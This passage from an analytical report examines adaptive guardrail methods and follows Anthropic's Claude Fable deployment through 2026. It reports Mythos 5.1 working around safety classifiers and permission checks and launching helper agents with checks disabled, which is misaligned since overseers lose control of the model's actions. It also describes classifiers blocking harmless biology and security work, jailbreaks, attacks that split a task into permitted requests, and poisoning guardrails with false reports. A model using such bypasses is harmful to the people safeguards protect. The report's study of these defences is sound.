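The Beta distribution describes how uncertain the rule's true accuracy is after those reports. With δ set at 5%, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being above the confidence value.

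| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Observed accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 22% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 76% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 66% |

LiSA uses a broad rule only if its confidence passes a threshold. Rules that allow requests and rules that refuse them have separate thresholds, so an operator who worries more about leaks can require more evidence before allowing a new kind of request.

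In simulations on three sets of privacy and agent-safety tasks, LiSA consistently did better than the fixed guardrail and other memory-based methods. Most of the improvement came from the narrow rules. LiSA with a small model also balanced speed and accuracy better than larger models without a memory. But the reports in these tests came from simulated use, so the results don't show how often or how accurately real users would report mistakes.

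### Revising written rules

Lattice, which had an F1 score of 86% on conversations about ethics, consists entirely of written rules that a language model applies. It looks for gaps by running a general safety check alongside its specific rules. If only the general check flags a conversation, Lattice treats it as a possible miss, generates harder versions of it and edits the rules. It broadens rules that miss attacks, narrows those that cause false alarms and merges those that overlap.

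Broadhurst and colleagues ran this process on 100 conversations about ethics without giving Lattice the correct labels. Lattice found eight possible gaps, generated 24 test cases and made five changes to its rules. F1 rose from 86% to 93%. The final score appears to come from the same 100 conversations in which Lattice found the gaps, so it may overstate how well the new rules would work on others.

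Written rules are easy for people to read and change. Lattice built its first set from 100 labelled conversations in 46 minutes, for about $20. However, Lattice flagged about 10% of harmless conversations in the main test, which is far too many for a large chatbot. Broadhurst and colleagues defend this rate as appropriate where misses are more dangerous than false alarms. Operators can give precision more weight when Lattice chooses its rules, but the reported results don't show how that would affect recall.

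### Forgetting earlier threats

A classifier trained on a new threat can get worse at detecting old ones. To prevent this, SESG starts each update from the original base model and trains it on the examples kept from every round. After five more updates, F1 on classical Chinese had fallen only from 96.65% to 96.24%. Restarting from the base model also keeps a bad update from carrying over to the next version.

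The deployment rule would have allowed a much larger loss. It compares each version only with the one before, so the score for a threat could drop four points in every round, falling from 96% to 76% after five updates, without breaking the five-point limit. A developer should also compare each new version's score with the best earlier score.

The rule doesn't cover general performance either. On six public benchmarks, the final SESG guardrail either beat the original or scored within about three points of it. But on one of them, OpenAI's moderation set, F1 dropped from 77.8% to 73.8% after the gambling update and then recovered to 76.8%. A check limited to earlier threats would have missed this drop.

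In Ming and colleagues' comparison, AdaptiveGuard scored within about three points of SESG on the general benchmarks, even though it keeps adjusting the same deployed model, which might seem more likely to cause forgetting. The comparison covers only six threats, and forgetting could get worse over a longer series of updates.

LiSA doesn't change the classifier, so its updates can't erase what the classifier has learned. LiSA's memory could still become cluttered with overlapping or outdated rules, so LiSA regularly rebuilds it from all the reports it has received. Lattice returns to its previous rules if a change lowers F1.

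### False and biased reports

An attacker could try to weaken a guardrail by reporting correct blocks as mistakes. SESG requires a person to confirm every trigger, and Ming and colleagues say they keep this step on purpose because it makes the system harder to poison. The step takes about two hours per update, which is little compared with the damage a poisoned update could do.

LiSA relies more on its confidence threshold. Kim and colleagues report that LiSA still works well when 20% of reports have the wrong label. Those errors, like honest mistakes, are spread over many rules. A coordinated group could aim all its false reports at one rule, and ten matching false reports would produce the same 76% confidence as ten honest ones. The narrow rules don't have to pass the threshold, because LiSA always shows them to the model with their counts of supporting and contradicting reports. An operator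 could reduce the risk by counting only one report per person and reviewing every new rule that allows something.

Even honest reports can be biased. A nurse whose question is blocked has a reason to complain, but someone who gets help with a crime does not. A public chatbot that learned only from users' reports would therefore tend to become more permissive over time. The bias should be weaker for the company agents LiSA is meant for, because a company whose agent leaks a client's data will want to report it. Self-assessment avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on user reports.

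### Patches that block too much

Blocking everything that resembles a new attack is often the quickest way to stop it. Hard negatives make an update less likely to over-block in this way. SESG's updates reduced both misses and false alarms on gambling requests, and its role-play update cut false alarms from 66.9% to 1.7% without increasing misses. These figures come from difficult test cases, not ordinary traffic.

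SESG and Lattice both use F1 to decide whether to accept a change, so they can accept a patch that over-blocks. Suppose a test set has 50 harmful and 50 harmless conversations, and the guardrail catches 40 of the harmful ones and flags four harmless ones. A patch that catches three more harmful conversations but also flags two more harmless ones raises F1 from about 85% to 87%, so Lattice would keep it. If the harmless test conversations are typical of real traffic, the patch would block another 4% of harmless use.

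A developer can prevent this by setting a separate limit on false alarms, measured on a large sample of ordinary traffic. A silent trial of the patch would provide that measurement. During an active attack there may be no time for a full trial, but the developer can run the old and new versions on the same recent traffic and review only the exchanges that the new version would block and the old one would allow.

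### Harm that looks ordinary

Systems that search for unusual inputs can miss harmful content in plain language. AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged none of the false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice, so AdaptiveGuard never adapted to either. The detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four threats. Ming and colleagues still gave AdaptiveGuard all the training examples for those four, but its final scores were lower than SESG's.

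The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the blue team and customers helped SESG find new threats, while AdaptiveGuard had to detect them without help. SESG's novelty score may have a similar weakness. It compares meaning instead of surface form, which should help with new topics, but a question about restaurants that contains a false claim may still score as similar to other questions about restaurants. Ming and colleagues tested rebalancing and reinforcement learning separately but didn't test the effect of the novelty score, so it is unclear how many threats SESG would find without people.

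Lattice has a different limitation. It detects a gap in its specific rules only when its general-purpose check flags something they missed, so it can't detect a harm that both miss.

Rare harms also take longer to find. If a new kind of harmful request appears twice a day, SESG needs about 15 days to collect a group of 30 before the 16-hour update can begin. Lowering the minimum to ten would cut the wait to five days but give the blue team more groups to check. For severe harms, a developer could avoid the wait by also sending individual high-priority flags from self-assessment straight to a reviewer.

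## Claude Fable from June to November 2026, a deployment followed through

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it knew that the model's guardrails would block many harmless requests. It changed them at least five times over the next five months, with different aims. Anthropic, which produced almost all the available figures, has published a good deal about how often Fable blocks requests but much less about how much harm the guardrails miss.

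### A launch with a wide safety margin

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable's extra classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When one of them flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

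In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure comes from the company's early data and includes correct flags. The 0.05% rate for the earlier classifiers counts exchanges rather than sessions, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. If a session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, roughly five times the earlier rate. The rate also varied widely between users. Fable sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, while a novelist might never have seen a fallback.

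Anthropic's previous biology classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed AI models built for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

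For cybersecurity, Fable used a cascade that began with a probe, like the production system described earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the cascade flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working exploits. However, it flagged them only after 27 turns on average. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in that test.

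The company also ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders to find flaws in the safeguards. It reported that more than 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, most of that work targeted a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. A separate competition against Fable itself had 2,000 submissions and no successes. If the submissions were independent, the upper 95% confidence limit on their success rate is about 0.15%. A real attacker would have had more freedom, because participants had no API access for highly automated attacks and couldn't go back a step after a block.

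UK AISI, which tested the launch version, made more progress. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about offensive hacking, and about two days later it could sometimes get Fable through several steps of a malicious task. By the launch date, it had not reliably got Fable to complete long tasks. In Anthropic's own test, an automated attacker that could rewind and retry after each block completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8.

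The safeguards behind this resistance also hindered harmless users in two fields, as the complaints about cancer questions and secure coding described earlier show. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, also told the news site CSO that Fable passed his routine incident response and forensic work to Opus. His experience suggests that the classifiers were recognising the subject of cybersecurity rather than signs of an attack. A classifier that flags a whole subject should cope fairly well with unfamiliar harmful requests in it, but it will also flag unfamiliar harmless ones.

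In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the safeguards were overeager but defends the launch: "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos. The alternative is Opus." On this view, a user who got Opus in 5% of sessions was better off than one who got it every time. That is a good argument for most users but a weak one for biologists, who got Opus's answers nearly every time and also had to accept a new rule that Anthropic would keep all Fable traffic for 30 days.

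### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic also limited Fable's help with building frontier AI models, such as designing training systems or AI chips. It was concerned about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker. The first version of the *System Card*, as quoted by a commenter on the forum Hacker News, states that these limits, unlike the others, "will not be visible to the user". Fable would become less effective on such requests.

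Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. He objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Many researchers also protested, and Anthropic backed down. By 11 June it had revised the system card, and flagged requests about frontier AI development now visibly fell back to Opus, as other flagged requests did.

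One argument for hiding a limit is that attackers learn from visible blocks. If they can't tell whether they have triggered the limit, they have to judge from the quality of the answer. A developer may therefore be able to draw a hidden limit more narrowly than a visible one that is equally hard to get round.

But honest users need the same information. At 0.03% of traffic, 3,000 exchanges in every 10 million would get a weakened answer. Someone whose harmless request was among them could spend days following bad advice, with no reason to rephrase the question, complain or try another model. Anthropic would lose the complaints that help it find false alarms. In terms of the cost rule, hiding a limit may reduce the number of false alarms, but each one does much more harm. Users who know that some answers are deliberately weakened also have reason to doubt the rest.

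The reversal therefore helped people with harmless requests but weakened resistance to attack somewhat. It probably had little effect on how well the classifier handled unfamiliar inputs, because it mainly changed what happened after the classifier flagged something.

### A bypass, an export ban and a stricter classifier

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days.

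Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It gave the same task to weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and many of them also found the flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. In the company's view, the researchers had got Fable to do routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked only as a precaution.

This is what a safety margin is meant to do. As in the earlier example of reworded requests, someone who just gets past the stricter cut-off succeeds only with requests inside the margin. Anthropic distinguishes these bypasses from universal jailbreaks and from narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a single harmful behaviour.

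Outsiders can't see where the margin ends. They know only that the system failed to block something it was set to block, and that its developer classifies the failure as harmless. Anthropic's tests on other models are more persuasive than its description of the margin, because anyone with the report could repeat them.

Fable came back with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, gives the same figure. The figure comes from the company and covers one technique that the developers already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks new attacks. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily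 strong".

Anthropic acknowledged that the update's new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, recalls that many users thought the model itself had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm then showed that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

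By its own account, Anthropic made ordinary programming worse to block something it considered almost harmless. The cost rule may explain why. For a developer, the harm from a miss includes what a government might do in response, which can be serious even when the exchange itself poses little danger. A second suspension would have cut off every user again.

### Rewriting the biology policy

On 7 August Anthropic announced the biology update described earlier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The classifier's rewritten constitution has detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.

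Fable could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help with more clinical work. It still handed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use it for their research. That other model was now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so users lost less from each remaining false alarm.

Part of the 85% must come from the change in policy. At launch, the classifier was meant to flag almost all biology, and dropping that instruction will reduce fallbacks even if the classifier is no better at telling requests apart. But the new policy is also harder to apply, because distinguishing coursework on viruses from dual-use research takes a more discriminating classifier than recognizing a biology question does. The new classifier is probably better at such distinctions, as Anthropic says.

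The 85% fall in total flags doesn't show how much better the new classifier is, because the total includes both correct and incorrect flags. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two versions of the new classifier, both of which reduce total flags by 85%.

| Classifier | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful or dual-use requests flagged | Harmful or dual-use requests missed | Total flagged |
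|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 900 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| New, with no extra misses | 50 | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| New, with 20 extra misses | 70 | 80 | 20 | 150 |

Anthropic's only statement about missed harm was that it had verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. "Generally" could describe either version in the table. To show which is right, the company could run the old and new classifiers on the same requests, label every request under the new policy and publish both error rates.

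People with harmless biology questions clearly benefited, but it is unknown whether the change made the guardrails less resistant to attack. A more detailed policy may also make errors more likely on unfamiliar requests, because the classifier has to make finer distinctions.

### Fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists safeguards, price and data retention as the three subjects of customer feedback that the release addressed. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

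Axios reports that Anthropic announced on X that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and that interventions on medical or biology questions would fall by 85%. The biology figure appears to repeat August's result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

The cybersecurity policy changed to let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was meant to block. The policy still forbids searching compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic argues that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers often don't, though it acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary.

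How much of the 60% came from this change depends on how many of the old interventions concerned source code. Write s for that share, and suppose that Fable 5.1 now allows all such requests. Since 40% of the interventions remain,

fall in all other interventions = 1 − 0.4 / (1 − s)

If s was 20%, other interventions fell by half. If it was 40%, they fell by a third. If it was 60%, the policy change explains the whole reduction, and other interventions did not fall.

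Separate evidence suggests that the classifier improved. Anthropic took cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as secure coding and fixing known flaws. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did. The published policy had classed such work as benign since Fable 5's return, so permission to search source code can't explain much of the drop. But the sessions came from older models and may not resemble the longer, harder tasks that people give Fable, so the test provides little evidence about how the classifier handles unfamiliar inputs.

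Fable 5.1 still blocked more of this defensive work than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 did. Anthropic had widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, but it reports fewer "false positives" than at Fable 5's launch. It defines these here as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests that the margin blocks on purpose. In August the company had called those false positives too. The user loses an answer under either definition, so the share of all harmless requests that Fable blocks would be a more useful figure.

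One benchmark result gives a rough idea of the effect on ordinary work. As paddo points out, Anthropic's table shows Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The two models have the same weights, and a footnote attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If that is right, the safeguards interrupted at least about 5% of the tasks, and probably more, because Opus 4.8 took over the interrupted tasks and would have completed some of them.

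Cybersecurity requests still fell back to Opus 4.8, even though biology requests had moved to Opus 5. As Fable improved and its substitute stayed the same, each false alarm in cybersecurity meant a larger drop in capability for the user. Falling back can also create risk. According to paddo, every successful attack in the system card's tests ran on the fallback model.

### What the Fable 5.1 tests show about missed harm

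The system card for Fable 5.1 contains the most detailed published evidence on whether the relaxed safeguards let more harm through. The classifiers "fully saturate" a fixed set of harmful cybersecurity examples, meaning they flagged essentially all of them. This is reassuring about plainly harmful requests, but a saturated test can't show whether a later version has become slightly worse.

A second test covered requests to find vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive requests involving source code than Fable 5 did, and was still meant to block requests involving binaries. Anthropic drew the examples from traffic flagged by its monitoring probes and had a language model grade them. If Fable's own probe tends to miss the same requests as those monitoring probes, the sample would contain few of the requests it misses.

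Anthropic also repeated its test with the automated attacker. Since June it had removed two tasks, added seven and replaced the grader, so the new results can't be compared with the earlier figure of 5%. It ran Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the revised set, eight times each, and found them about equally robust. This is the fairest published comparison between the two versions, because the attacker could see each block and try something else.

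Three outside organisations tested Fable 5.1 under contract or with their own tasks:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable alone.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use ones. No successes in 100 puts the upper 95% limit at about 3%, if the questions were independent.

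These testers are independent of Anthropic's safeguards team, but the company published their results in its own document.

In four sessions, testers from Trajectory Labs produced a working exploit by dividing the work into requests that the policy allows and leaving the critical steps to a less capable model. When they stated their real objective, Fable's safeguards blocked them. Anthropic expects that the weaker model could have produced comparable results without Fable. Even a better classifier could not have stopped these sessions by judging each request separately, because the policy permitted every request. Catching them would require reviewing everything an account does, and that would still miss whatever the attacker does with another company's model.

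Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 itself working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. Together with cases in which the model started helper agents with their permission checks disabled, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. They matter because guardrail designers usually assume that attempts to evade a guardrail will come from the user.

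The model's trained refusals also became slightly weaker. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives the model), 5.3% of Fable 5.1's responses to harmful requests gave some help, up from 3.1% for Fable 5. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.01% to zero. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the harmful requests came from questions about illegal drugs, which the cybersecurity and biology classifiers don't cover. On Claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 both gave some help in about 0.5% of responses to harmful requests.

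Overall, people with harmless cybersecurity requests benefited from Fable 5.1, and the tests found no clear loss of resistance to attack. The evidence for this is considerably better than for the August biology update.

### Fable 5.2 and the November pause

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing on Claude.ai and two other products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, although rounding makes this estimate imprecise.

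Pogorelec's description of what Fable blocks still includes penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. This suggests that better classification contributed more to the drop in blocks than it had in September. The evidence is weak because a narrower safety margin would produce the same drop without changing the list. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1. If so, harmless users benefited without any loss of attack resistance, but both the claim and the block counts come from the company.

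Interventions clearly fell, but multiplying the successive reductions does not give a reliable total. Two cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity interventions, and cuts of 85% and 40% would leave 9% of the biology ones, if the figures were comparable. However, the August figure is for fallbacks in testing, the September one is for interventions per session for some users, and the November one is for blocks in early use of a different model. People may also have stopped asking Fable questions that it used to block.

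Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

Anthropic had rejected this option in June. In its August post, the company explained that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months, so it had chosen to launch with a very broad one. Broad filters become a worse trade-off as models improve. Each miss becomes more dangerous, which calls for a wider margin, as it did for Fable 5.1, and each fallback to an older model becomes a bigger loss for the user.

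Thezvi's comparison also applies to the pause. While it lasts, the public can't use a new frontier model for harmful or harmless purposes, and the alternative is Fable 5.2. Harmless users therefore miss out on whatever improvement over Fable 5.2 Anthropic would otherwise have released.
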